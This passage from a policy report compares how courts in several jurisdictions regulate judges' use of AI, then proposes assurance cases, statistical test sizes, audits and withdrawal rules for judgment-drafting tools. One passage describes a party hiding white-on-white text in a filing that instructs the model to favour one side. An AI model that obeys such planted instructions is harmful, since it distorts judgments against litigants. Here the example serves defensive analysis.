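The texts differ in legal force. The EU AI Act is legislation, and Brazil's resolution binds the country's courts. England and Wales, Quebec and the US federal courts have guidance for judges, and India's regulations came out as a draft. All of them accept AI for routine administrative work, and most have no separate rule on running a hearing, so the table covers the other four steps.

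| Rules | Research and summary | Drafting reasons | Proposing the outcome | Deciding alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 2025 and 2026 | Summaries yes, research into unfamiliar law discouraged | Not expressly banned, but AI must not displace the judge's reasoning | AI must not determine outcomes or displace the judge's assessment of evidence | No |
| Quebec, 2026 | Only to find information in specified sources | No, though AI may revise the judge's own text | No | No |
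| India, draft of 2026 | Yes, with approval and supervision | Unclear | Forbidden for judgments, sentences and witness credibility | No |
| US federal courts, interim guidance of 2025 | Yes, with verification | Not expressly banned | Caution against delegating core functions | Caution against delegating core functions |
| Brazil, 2025 | Yes, low risk | Low risk if the judge instructs and finalises | High risk, and not with private or external models | No |
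| China, 2022 | Yes | Yes, as assistance | For reference only | No |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Mostly high risk | High risk if the tool applies the law to the facts | High risk | The final decision must stay with a human |

In England and Wales, the guidance of October 2025 advises individual judges, and the position statement of October 2026 also covers which tools they get. Under the statement, as Scottish Legal News summarises it, judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have no web access. That stops an agent from seeing public comments on a dispute while it researches the law, but the tool then needs its own up-to-date legal database. The 2025 guidance also applies to clerks and other staff, which is important because a clerk and an intern introduced the errors in the two faulty American orders. In Canadian Lawyer's survey *How Canada's courts are regulating,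 using, and evaluating generative AI*, only three courts said they had rules for law clerks.

Quebec's guidelines are the strictest. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision Against You?* (Lee, 2026) reports that they forbid judges to use AI for legal reasoning, analysing facts, assessing evidence or credibility, determining the outcome or drafting the reasons. Judges may use AI to correct, rephrase or translate their own text. But they may not enter draft judgments into commercial tools, and they have no approved secure tool yet, so for now they can hardly use AI even to edit judgments. According to the Court of Québec's *Judges' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the guidelines are meant particularly for courts without such a tool, so the courts might relax them once they have one.

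India's draft is harder to interpret. According to The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026), Regulation 20 strictly forbids using AI to reach judgments or sentences or to determine whether a witness is credible. But the draft also bars outcomes that rest on algorithmic decision-making "alone" or "solely" on AI-generated material. A judge who read the whole file and then adopted a sum proposed by AI would seem to break the first rule but comply with the second. The Supreme Court took comments until June 20, 2026, and it is unclear whether it has since adopted the regulations.

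The interim guidance that the Administrative Office of the US Courts sent to federal judges in July 2025 is much looser. It allows judges and staff to use and test AI, cautions against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases, and tells users to verify the output independently. It also encourages each court to write its own policy, but in December 2025 about a quarter of the federal judges surveyed still had no policy. After the two faulty orders, Senator Grassley urged the judiciary to adopt formal measures and warned that Congress would otherwise step in, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*. Some state courts have their own rules, and New York's apply to all of its state courts, according to the New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use*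 (2025).

In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued opinions on judicial AI that bar AI from ever deciding in a judge's place, however far the technology advances, and allow judges to decline to use it or stop at any time. Within those limits, the court encourages tools that examine evidence, find similar cases and help draft documents.

UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for courts and tribunals offer non-binding principles, such as human oversight and auditability, that national courts can build into their own rules. AI Spectrum India's *Paraguay introduces responsible AI use in judicial system* mentions them as background to a new Paraguayan Supreme Court policy that lets AI assist decisions but not replace human intervention.

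### Where Brazil draws the line

Brazil has the most detailed rules, in the National Council of Justice's *Resolution No. 615/2025*. It bans some tools, classes others as high or low risk, and sets duties for each class. The banned tools include those that don't let the user change the proposed result. The resolution also bars courts from justifying a decision with a tool that predicts reoffending from someone's traits or behaviour, which would probably rule out using a COMPAS score as the Wisconsin judge did.

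An AI tool is high risk if it reaches conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts or about the size of the damages, or if it evaluates disputed evidence. A tool that produces supporting text for a ruling is low risk, provided that the judge supervises it and finalises the document based on the judge's own instructions. In the invoice claim, asking the tool to explain why the restaurant owes €3,000 would be low risk, while asking it how much the restaurant owes would be high risk.

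Judges may use public chatbots through a private subscription only for low-risk tasks, and only if they have had training and their court offers no suitable tool. They therefore may not put the second question to ChatGPT. It is less clear whether they could put it to a tool that a court had built itself. Ferrari and colleagues, one of whom helped to draft the resolution, write that judges may not ask generative AI what they should decide. But the resolution bans AI from making decisions autonomously, without the judge's guidance and review, and it regulates high-risk tools rather than forbidding them. A court could argue that its own tool may recommend €3,000 as long as the judge is free to reject the figure.

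Some existing tools may be hard to classify. ASSIS, built by Rio de Janeiro's state court, drafts decisions from the case file and earlier rulings. This looks like low-risk drafting if the judge supplies the outcome, but if the judge supplies only the file, ASSIS has to generate the outcome too.

### How the EU AI Act treats courts

The AI Act regulates tools according to their intended purpose. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes AI meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also includes similar tools for arbitration and other alternatives to court if the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

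The Act's preamble excludes purely ancillary administrative work, such as anonymising judgments or communication between staff. Article 6 adds a broader exemption for tools on the list that pose no significant risk, including by not materially influencing the decision. Such a tool must do at least one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
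- detect departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that a person will make

A tool that corrects the grammar of a judge's finished reasons is clearly exempt from the AI Act's high-risk category. A tool that summarises the evidence is harder to classify. It prepares for the judge's assessment, but it could change the result if its summary leaves out photographs submitted as evidence. The provider (the company or body that develops the tool) makes the classification itself and must document it. A tool that profiles people is always high risk. Brazil's list of low-risk uses closely resembles the AI Act's exemptions, but it also includes drafting from the judge's instructions, which the Act does not exempt by name.

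The provider of a high-risk tool must manage its risks, use suitable data, document how it works, build in automatic logging and design it so that people can oversee it. The tool must be appropriately accurate, and the provider must state its level of accuracy in the instructions. The court that uses the tool must follow the instructions, monitor the tool's performance, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As a public body, the court must also assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

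The EU AI Act's duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The 2026 amendments, part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027. European courts therefore have 16 more months to buy and test tools before the main safeguards take effect.

Because the Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, it may also miss much of what judges do with AI. OpenAI does not sell ordinary ChatGPT as a tool for judges, so a judge who pastes a file into it is probably not using a product that OpenAI had to treat as high risk. A court that set up the same model as a research assistant for its judges could take on the provider's duties, since the Act transfers them to anyone who gives a general tool a high-risk purpose. The known errors have come from unofficial tools, which the law covers less clearly than official ones.

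### What "human review" leaves open

In England and Wales, the responsible judge must have "reviewed, verified and approved" every AI output used in judicial work, according to the position statement quoted in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026). India's draft calls for a "Human-in-the-Loop", and Brazil's resolution calls for guidance, interpretation, verification and review. None of these phrases specifies what the judge should compare the output with.

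Suppose a judge receives a draft that orders the restaurant to pay €4,000. The judge looks up the cited provisions, finds that they exist, corrects two sentences and signs. The judge has reviewed the draft in the ordinary sense, but would have to read the defence to discover that the draft ignores the misprints.

The English guidance partly fills the gap. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges that they "must always read the underlying documents" and should check legal material against authoritative sources. Similarly, the Supreme Court of Victoria's guidelines say that AI does not replace reading or listening to the evidence and submissions, according to Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia's Supreme Court of Victoria*. These rules are better because they describe something a judge either did or did not do. They still don't require the judge to check whether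 the draft answers each decisive argument or whether the order stays within the claim.

The AI Act requires whoever oversees a high-risk tool to be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or stop the tool. These requirements concern how the overseer understands and uses the tool, so a judge could meet all of them and still not know which parts of a draft judgment to check.

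The English guidance also mentions that a party can hide "white text" in a document, such as white letters on a white background, which a model can read but a person cannot. The printer's lawyer could embed an instruction to treat the owner's approval of the proofs as decisive. To address this, the guidance stresses the judge's personal responsibility. A judge who knows the file might notice that the resulting draft is one-sided, but would have little chance of finding the cause. Software that removes or flags hidden text before the model reads the file would address the problem more directly.

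### What the parties learn

English judges generally do not have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, and their guidance makes no exception for AI. In Brazil, judges decide whether to mention in a ruling that AI helped draft it. The American interim guidance recommends only that judges consider disclosure. None of these three sets of rules gives a losing party the right to learn that AI drafted the ruling.

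The AI Act goes further and, once its high-risk duties apply, requires a court to tell a natural person when it uses such a tool to help decide a matter concerning them. People for whom the decision has legal effects can also ask for an explanation of the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. The duty to notify covers only natural persons, so a restaurant owner sued personally would have to be told, while a company that ran the restaurant might not be.

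Courts tend to demand more openness about AI use from lawyers and witnesses than from judges. Judge Cronan in New York now requires lawyers to disclose any AI use and certify that they personally reviewed the filing for accuracy. In England, the Civil Justice Council has recommended that witness statements and expert reports include a declaration of AI use in preparing them, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). The difference has some justification, since a witness statement is evidence that the other side may test, while a judge's deliberations are confidential. Parties still have the right to be heard on any facts or legal grounds that AI added, even where the rules on AI do not mention them.

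A duty to disclose AI use would be more useful if it covered only tools that summarise evidence, add legal or factual material, draft reasons or propose an outcome, and required the judge to name the task. If the judge said only that AI was used, the restaurant would not know whether the tool had corrected the judge's spelling or proposed the €4,000. If judges had to disclose every use, parties would receive so many routine notices that they might stop reading them.

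### Records and prior testing

Under Brazil's resolution, a judge may choose not to mention AI in the ruling, but the court's internal system must automatically record that generative AI helped to draft it. These records would provide a count of AI-assisted rulings, which nobody has elsewhere, and an auditor could draw a random sample from them. But the records are for statistics, monitoring and audits, and the resolution does not give a party access to the entry for its own case. The restaurant could therefore be appealing against a judgment without knowing that the court's own system lists it as AI-assisted.

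Under the AI Act, a court must keep the automatic logs of a high-risk tool for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Six months may be too short. The customer in the dispute over $50,000 of invoices lost money from its account six years after the default judgment. By then, a court that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted any record of how a tool had checked whether the papers were served.

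Brazil has detailed rules on testing AI tools before use, but they apply mainly to high-risk tools. For these, a court must use representative test data where technically possible, take measures against bias, assess the tool's impact, if possible with lawyers, prosecutors and public defenders, and publish the findings. A tool that drafts rulings from a judge's instructions is classed as low risk and needs only registration before use and periodic review. This lighter treatment makes sense for a single ruling whose outcome the judge has already decided, but less sense for a tool that drafts thousands of rulings.

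In England and Wales, a steering group must assess legal, ethical, operational and security issues before a new tool or use can go ahead. Earlier pilots tested how reliable the tools were and how much human checking they needed. India's draft requires an audit at least once a year but lets the courts carry it out in-house. Under the AI Act, providers of tools for courts generally assess their own compliance. Neither the Act nor the Brazilian resolution sets a maximum error rate, so two courts could get the same test results for the same tool and disagree about whether it is good enough.

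### When a judge breaks the rules

The English guidance makes judges personally responsible for whatever they issue in their name, but sets no penalty for ignoring its advice. In Brazil, the national AI committee monitors breaches "without a disciplinary nature". It can set a deadline for correcting a fault and report violations to the authorities that can act on them. Courts must suspend, correct or withdraw a biased tool and report harmful incidents within 72 hours. The definition of an incident covers negative effects on system operations, data security or service delivery. An invented precedent in a judgment might count as a negative effect on service delivery, but this is not explicit in the text.

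The AI Act has the heaviest penalties, aimed mostly at suppliers, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover for breaches of the main high-risk duties. Each member state decides whether to fine public bodies, and market regulators must not interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity. That restriction protects judicial independence, but it also makes it easier for a regulator to act against a defective tool than against a judge who relies on it carelessly.

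Neither the English guidance nor Brazil's resolution makes a ruling void because a judge used AI improperly, so the losing party has to rely on ordinary grounds of appeal, such as inadequate reasons or the lack of a chance to comment. The Montreal arbitration shows that this can work, since the court annulled the award without a special rule on AI. But that award cited invented authorities, which anyone could check. If a judge in Quebec secretly had a chatbot write sound reasons, this would breach the guidelines, but the losing party would probably never find out.

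### Whether AI should draft the reasons

The Quebec guidelines, as quoted by The Canadian Press, justify their restrictions on the grounds that generative AI has "neither judgment nor conscience" and is not accountable to anyone. Lee also argues that a system whose reasoning even its designers cannot follow fits poorly with Canada's Charter, which gives anyone charged with an offence the right to an independent and impartial tribunal.

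These arguments are strongest when AI chooses the outcome. A judge who has already decided the case and uses AI only to write up the decision has still exercised their own conscience and remains accountable. The better argument for banning AI drafting as well is that judges who write their own reasons may notice that the decision is wrong. A ban is also simple to apply, because nobody has to decide how thorough a review must be. There is also little evidence that judges reliably catch errors in generated drafts.

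The main argument for letting judges use AI to draft rulings is the caseload. *Brazilian Choices in Regulating Generative AI* (Ferrari, 2025) reports that Brazil has about 80 million pending cases. Judges there close more than 2,000 cases a year on average, or 8.6 final rulings per working day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than an hour for each ruling, even without counting time spent on procedural orders. Sir Geoffrey Vos, then the head of civil justice in England and Wales, likewise expected AI to make justice quicker and its cost more proportionate (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, 2026). But the same caseload also leaves judges little time to check a draft.

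A second argument is that judges will use AI anyway. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project Summary of Results* (2026) says that several of its judges were already using AI without institutional oversight by 2024, and that the court set up its pilot to supervise such use. *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project* (Millán, 2025) reports that the pilot was to include help with draft judgments, but not with decisions. Less than a year later, the same court joined guidelines that bar AI from drafting reasons. In *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (Canadian Lawyer, 2026), the lawyer Dmitry Shniger objects that the guidelines list prohibitions without explaining how judges should use the technology. A ban did not stop the intern in New Jersey from using AI, and a ban that judges ignore in private may be worse than permission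 with conditions, because nobody records or checks the use.

A strict ban is therefore most defensible where judges have time to write and the court can offer them safe tools for other tasks. In a system as overloaded as Brazil's, many judges would probably ignore a ban. It makes more sense there to allow AI drafting only after the judge has settled the outcome and the main reasons, which seems to be the intent of the low-risk category. Brazil's internal register could help enforce this condition if it included the judge's instructions to the model, but the resolution requires it to record only that the judge used AI.

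## What proof a court should demand before use

The rules require courts to test AI tools but rarely set a minimum standard for the results. In *Artificial intelligence & justice*, a review of UK evidence, Sargeant (2026) counted 45 tools in use or development in civil, family and administrative justice, and found public evaluations of only a small minority. None of the UK evaluations examined whether human oversight of the tools worked.

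Before letting a tool draft judgments, a court needs an argument that the tool is fit for that task in that court, with each step supported by a test. Engineers call such an argument an assurance case, or a safety case if it concerns safety. Rare errors take many test drafts to detect. After three hundred flawless drafts, a court can conclude only that the error rate is probably below about 1%.

### How an assurance case works

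The ICO's *Argument-based assurance cases*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator that is currently under review, describes four parts of an assurance case: a goal, such as fairness; claims that must be true for the tool to reach it; evidence for those claims; and arguments for why the evidence is good enough. For a drafting tool, one claim might be that it cites only law in force. A record of 3,000 checked citations is evidence for that claim, but someone still has to argue that those citations resemble the ones the tool will produce next year.

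Safety cases come from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers start from a precise specification. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the method needs changes for AI. Developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it, and its behaviour depends on the instructions and documents it receives. Good results for the underlying model are therefore not enough, and a court has to test the whole tool, including its hidden instructions and the documents it searches.

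Several proposals adapt assurance cases to rights and fairness. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) defines an assurance case as an argument that assures another party about a property of an AI system. *Fair by design* (2024) uses fairness as the top-level claim for a tool that supports clinical decisions. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) separates the manufacturer's claim, which covers the intended use, from the operator's claim, which covers the actual use. A vendor could thus argue that its tool drafts sound judgments in general, but the court would have to show that the tool does so with its own judges and cases.

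Proposals written for courts rely more on questionnaires. DAKSH's *AI for Justice* (2026), a report on Indian courts, recommends four assessments, covering the court's readiness, the risks of the particular use, the tool itself and its performance after launch. The United Nations Development Programme supported the work and says it helped inform the Indian Supreme Court's guidelines on AI. In Australia, the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Governance to support AI innovation* recommends an assurance framework specific to courts. Staff would rate how likely and serious various risks are, including the risk that a tool undermines people's rights to challenge decisions.

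Questionnaires help courts decide what to test, but a score can hide a flaw serious enough to rule a tool out. DAKSH suggests that courts go ahead with a high-risk tool only if it scores at least 60% in the technical assessment. A tool could reach 60% with excellent documentation and still ignore half of the defences it reads. In an assurance case, strong documentation cannot make up for that failure, because every necessary claim has to hold.

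The evidence should also come from tests the vendor doesn't control. *Generative AI in legal* (Runyon, 2025), an article published by Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI, recommends that courts develop and regularly review their own benchmarks. Government audits of AI are not always a good model for this. When the UK's Home Office piloted a tool that summarises asylum cases, it investigated over-reliance by interviewing staff, none of whom felt that a summary had influenced their decision. Sargeant points out that this evidence is self-reported, and the war crimes experiment with federal judges suggests that people often don't notice what has influenced them.

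### An assurance case for small-claims judgments

Suppose a court wants a tool that reads the claim, the defence, the evidence and the hearing record, then drafts a judgment with a proposed order. The judge writes down a provisional outcome before opening the draft.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, offers a general top-level claim that the system will do its job within set limits, without creating unacceptable risks, for as long as it is in use. The court should make this claim specific enough to test. For example, it could claim that when its trained judges use version 4 of the tool for disputes over goods and services worth up to €5,000, fewer than 1 in 1,000 issued judgments contain a serious error, and parties can get such errors corrected. A serious error could be one that changes who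 wins, changes the sum awarded by more than 5%, or breaches a party's right to be heard.

| Sub-claim | Test | Result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The draft cites real law | Software looks up every citation, and a lawyer reads the cited passages | An invented case, or a repealed rule that affects the order |
| It answers every issue raised | A lawyer lists the decisive issues from the file before reading the draft | A missing defence that could change the order |
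| It follows procedure | A lawyer checks service, the limits of the claim and whether the parties could answer everything in the draft | An award that nobody claimed, or a ground that nobody could contest |
| It treats like cases alike | The court reruns files with an irrelevant detail changed, and also unchanged | A shift in outcomes larger than the ordinary variation |
| Judges catch errors, and the court can reverse the rest | The court plants known errors in drafts and rehearses a correction | Judges miss too many, or money changes hands before the correction |

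Before testing, the court has to decide how many failures it will accept for each sub-claim. *Responsible by design*, a session of the US National Center for State Courts, ties acceptable error rates to a tool's use and audience. One invented case in 3,000 drafts may be tolerable if a citation check always runs before the judge signs, but not if the check is optional.

Checking that a citation exists is relatively easy. *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) also calls for a system to distinguish the reasoning that decided an earlier case from the court's passing remarks. Only a lawyer who reads the case can tell whether a draft has confused the two.

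In the invoice claim, the lawyer's list of issues would include the misprints, the approval of the proofs and the telephone call. The lawyer should write the list before reading the draft, because a fluent draft makes a missing issue harder to notice. Completion scores from simulated trials measure how an agent runs a hearing, not what ends up in the judgment, so they do not replace the procedural check.

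To test for equal treatment, the court can use the same methods that test for the influence of irrelevant details and for persuadability. It should add some easy cases, which Suttle and Lillis did not test, and give the side that should clearly lose a much better advocate. If this changes the proposed order, the sub-claim of equal treatment fails.

Planting errors in drafts would show what share of serious errors judges correct, which no study has yet measured. If judges corrected 45 out of 50 planted errors, the court could be 95% confident that they correct at least about 80% of errors of that kind. The planted errors should resemble the tool's own, such as a defence omitted from the reasons, because judges may miss subtle mistakes even if they easily spot crude ones. Judges may also read more carefully when they know about the test, so 80% could be too optimistic for ordinary work. The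 test should use closed cases so that no planted error can reach a party.

Each added sub-claim also lowers the court's confidence in the whole case. If the court is 95% confident in each of five independent sub-claims, its confidence that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. To be 95% confident in the whole case, it would need about 99% confidence in each. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that such high confidence would be very hard to reach when every claim must hold, and suggests that several different arguments for the same claim might help. For example, a court could support the claim about citations with both a software check and a lawyer's review.

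### How many clean cases are enough

If a tool makes a serious error in a share p of cases, and the errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean result would still have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a tool makes no errors in 300 test cases, the upper bound on its error rate is about 1%. The average district in the Pakistani study by Mehmood and colleagues resolved about 29,200 cases a year. If the tool drafted all of those judgments, a 1% error rate would mean 292 faulty rulings a year. The true rate could be much lower, but the test cannot rule out 1%. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the court needs about 3,000 cases without an error, and even that would allow up to about 29 faulty rulings a year.

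If the test finds an error, the court needs a larger sample to reach the same conclusion.

| Serious errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

A court should plan a test that allows some errors, because a good tool will often fail one that allows none. If a tool's true error rate is 0.05%, half the rate the court permits, it has only about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error.

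The court must also fix the sample size in advance and count every test. A tool with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-case test without an error. If the vendor runs 20 such tests and reports only the best, the chance that the reported test shows no errors rises to about 63%.

The calculation also assumes that the examiners notice every serious error. If they notice only half, 300 cases without a recorded error give an upper bound of 2% on the serious error rate, or 584 rulings a year.

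Human review lowers the error rate. If at most 1% of drafts contain a serious error and judges correct at least 80% of those, at most 0.2% of issued judgments are faulty, or about 58 a year. Confidence in this combined figure is lower than 95% because both bounds have to be right. The figure also leaves out any sound drafts that judges make worse.

Finally, a tool can have a low error rate overall but a high one for a rare type of case. If 2% of small claims involve a counterclaim, a random sample of 300 claims will include about six with counterclaims. If the tool makes no errors on those six, the court can conclude only that its error rate for counterclaims is below about 39%. The court should therefore test the tool on extra cases of any rare but difficult type, or exclude that type from the tool's scope.

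### Why errors come in clusters

The sample sizes above are too small if one error makes another more likely. A judge who misunderstands the rule on late complaints gets their own cases wrong, but other judges may still apply the rule correctly. If a drafting tool misapplies the rule, it can repeat the error in every similar case in every court that uses the tool.

Statisticians adjust for this by calculating how many independent cases a sample is worth:

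effective cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of cases, m is the number of cases of each type, and ρ measures how strongly errors within a type are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Suppose the 300 cases consist of 30 types with ten cases each. If ρ is 0.5, they provide as much information as about 55 independent cases, and the upper bound rises from 1% to more than 5%. If ρ is 1, they provide only as much as 30 independent cases, and the bound is almost 10%. A test that finds no errors can't be used to estimate ρ, so the court has to assume a value, and it should include as many types of case in the test as it can.

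Clustering also changes whom the errors affect. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 1%, the 292 faulty rulings would be scattered across all kinds of claims. But if they came from a single systematic fault, they might all concern tenants' deposits, and every tenant with that kind of claim would lose money.

A fault in the shared parts of a tool can spread as easily as a fault in the model. All judges who used JudgeGPT worked with the same hidden instructions, and about 85% of the court opinions in its search collection came from a single database. An incorrect text in that database could have reached judges in any of the 118 courts in the experiment.

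Adding a second AI to check the first helps less than it seems, and the best independent check is still a person who has read the file. Two checks that each catch 90% of errors let only 1% past both if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same errors. A checker based on the same model is likely to share some of its weaknesses, and one from another company may too. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the level of the court was one of the details that most often changed the sentence across models from different developers.

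One advantage of systematic errors is that once a court has found one, it can search for the others, provided it knows which judgments the tool helped to draft.

### What an update does to old results

The company behind a language model may replace it without asking the court, whereas aircraft software stays the same after certification. Lee and colleagues point out that such changes invalidate earlier evidence. Sargeant adds that a newer model can improve on some tasks and get worse on others, and that the vendor can change the instructions, the filters or the search collection while keeping the model. A tool that stays the same can also become less accurate when the law changes. JudgeGPT's collection of opinions ended in 2024, so unless someone updates it, the tool cannot retrieve a later decision that overrules one of them.

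The 3,000 clean cases for version 4 therefore do not establish an error rate for version 5. The court can rerun the same cases to check quickly whether the update broke something that used to work. But if the vendor has seen those cases, it may have corrected the tool specifically for them, so the court should keep its test files secret and add new ones each time.

A full retest of 3,000 drafts would cost $120,000 to $150,000, assuming an hour per case and the $40 to $50 an hour that Han and colleagues paid their annotators. Retesting after four updates a year could cost $600,000. A court should therefore insist on a contract that fixes the version, requires notice of any change and keeps the old version available during testing. It can then run the full test only for a new model and a smaller one for changes such as a corrected template.

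Sargeant suggests supplementing rigorous evaluations with quicker cycles of testing and adjustment, but accepts that the quicker cycles are less reliable. For a drafting tool, quick tests are good for finding common faults early but cannot rule out rare ones.

### From closed files to live cases

A court can collect much of this evidence before the tool affects anyone. It can test the tool on closed cases, then run it alongside judges, and only then use it in a limited number of real judgments.

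In a test on closed cases, the tool works on complete files in an isolated system. Court Services Victoria, which supports the Australian state's courts, is developing an isolated laboratory that will use only test data. The files should include unpublished cases or cases from after the model's training, so that the model cannot have seen the judgments. Parties can place text in their filings to manipulate a model, so the test should include attempts to do this. The main weakness of closed cases is that they are tidier than live ones. The Victorian Law Reform Commission cites Australian government guidance that tightly controlled tests may not reflect a tool's full risks.

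Running the tool in parallel solves part of this problem. The tool drafts a judgment in each new case, and the judge writes the actual judgment without seeing the draft. Experts then read every pair in which the orders differ. They also read a random sample of those in which the orders agree, because the judge and the tool may have missed the same defence. The average Pakistani district would produce 3,000 cases in a little over five weeks. A court with 2,000 small claims a year would need 18 months, so smaller courts would have to pool their cases, which they could do only if their procedures were similar.

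Parallel running cannot show how judges behave once they have the drafts. To find out, the court needs to use the tool in a limited number of live cases, starting with low-value disputes where it can easily reverse a payment. Experts who have the case file but don't know whether the tool was involved should review a random sample of the issued judgments, including some written without it for comparison.

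Suppose the court re-examines 5% of 29,200 judgments, or 1,460 a year. If the true rate of serious errors is 1%, the sample should contain about 15 a year, with a 71% chance of finding at least one in the first month. If the true rate is 0.1%, there is a 23% chance of finding none in the whole year. Random re-examination can therefore quickly detect that a tool has become much worse, but takes longer to confirm that it is still reliable. The court should re-examine a larger share of default judgments, since nobody else is likely to report errors in them.

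The two lawyers in the Pakistani study often disagreed about which of two judgments was better. Replacing them with models would not solve this, because GPT and Google's Gemini agreed on only 70% of comparisons where neither declared a tie. Deciding whether a judgment ignored a defence is probably easier than deciding which of two is better written, but experts will still sometimes disagree. Two experts should therefore read each file separately, and a third should settle their disagreements.

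### Records, disclosure and a human rehearing

If the court discovers in June that the tool has mishandled tenants' deposits since February, it has to find every affected judgment. DAKSH recommends an audit trail that identifies which version of the tool was behind each decision and who was authorised to make that decision. The court should also keep the instructions, the documents the tool retrieved, the draft and the judge's provisional note. Comparing the note with the draft and the final judgment would show how often judges changed their minds after reading a draft, which is a rough measure of anchoring. The court needs these records for at least as long as someone can enforce the judgment.

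Parties do not need all of these records, but they should learn what the tool did and which version was used, and see any material it added to the file. The Victorian Law Reform Commission also recommends a public inventory of all AI tools in the courts, updated every year. Connecticut's courts already publish one. Lawyers can use an inventory to learn which tools to ask about, but not whether a tool helped draft a particular judgment, so the court needs both kinds of disclosure.

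Disclosure does little for someone who cannot afford to act on it. The restaurant's owner will not hire a lawyer to recover €1,000. A rehearing by a human should therefore be free, and a party should be able to get one by filing a short form, without proving that the AI made a mistake. A different judge should conduct it without seeing the draft, and the court should suspend payment until the rehearing is over. DAKSH goes further and suggests that parties should be able to opt out of AI in their case from the start.

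Easy rehearings would disadvantage the winning side. The printer would wait longer for the money, and a debtor could ask for a rehearing only to gain time. A short deadline, perhaps three weeks, would limit this. When the court itself discovers a fault, the deadline should not apply, and the court should contact the affected parties, because most of them will not know that anything went wrong. If one in ten of the people affected by 292 faulty rulings asked for a rehearing, about 263 of those rulings would stand.

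### When to withdraw the tool

Before launch, the court should write down the conditions for withdrawing the tool, while it has spent little money on it and does not yet rely on it. The court should suspend use immediately after certain events, such as an unannounced change of model or an issued judgment that relies on an invented case. For other errors, a simple statistical rule can distinguish chance from a real problem.

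With about 122 re-examined judgments a month, the court could suspend the tool whenever the experts find two or more serious errors in the same month. If the true rate is 0.1%, this would happen by chance in less than 1% of months, or about once in 12 years. If the true rate is 1%, the rule has a 35% chance of stopping the tool in any month and a 92% chance within six months. The court would issue about 15,000 judgments in those six months, and about 146 would contain a serious error. A court that found this too slow would have to re-examine more cases. The court should also suspend the tool if two errors found months apart share a cause, because there are probably more like them.

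Judges should also be able to stop using the tool in an individual case. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* recommends that people who work with such systems keep clear authority to override them. That authority has little practical effect if judges must justify every departure from a draft but never have to explain why they accepted one.

A court can realistically withdraw the tool only if it can still do the work itself. The estimate of savings from JudgeGPT assumed that eight judges with the tool could replace ten without it. A court that had cut two of every ten posts would face a growing backlog as soon as it switched the tool off, so it would be under pressure to keep using a faulty tool.

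### Why judges don't face the same tests

Nobody asks a new judge to decide 3,000 cases without a serious error, and hardly any court re-examines a random sample of its judges' rulings. A court that holds machines to a much higher standard than people may reject a tool that would have reduced its errors.

Judges do face tests such as selection, training and appeals, but none of these measures an error rate. A better reply is that a tool's errors could affect far more cases. The judges in the Pakistani study decided about 115 cases a month, so a judge with a mistaken view of the law might affect some of roughly 1,400 cases a year. A tool that drafted the judgments of 118 courts of average size would affect about 3.4 million. A tool is also much easier to test, since a court can give it the same file a hundred times without interfering with judicial independence.

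These replies justify testing the tool more thoroughly than a judge, but not demanding perfection. Lee and colleagues describe a common solution for systems without an agreed right answer, which is to show that the new system is no worse than the one it replaces. In the Los Angeles audit, 4% of default judgments had a major defect that should have prevented them. If the tool produced no major defects in about 75 test cases, that would be enough to show that its error rate was below 4%. But the audit covered only 188 judgments, so the true human rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. To be confident that the tool's rate was below 2%, the court would need about 150 test cases with no major defects.

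This comparison requires courts to measure their own errors, which many would find uncomfortable. Sargeant notes that the justice system has a weaker tradition of independent evaluation than other public services. An audit could report results for a whole court without naming judges, which would protect them from pressure over particular rulings. If it found serious errors in 4% of ordinary judgments and in 1% of those drafted with the tool, rejecting the tool for missing a target of 0.1% would leave more people with wrong judgments. The court would still have to check who is affected by the remaining errors, because a tool could reduce the total while increasing errors for people who write their own defences.
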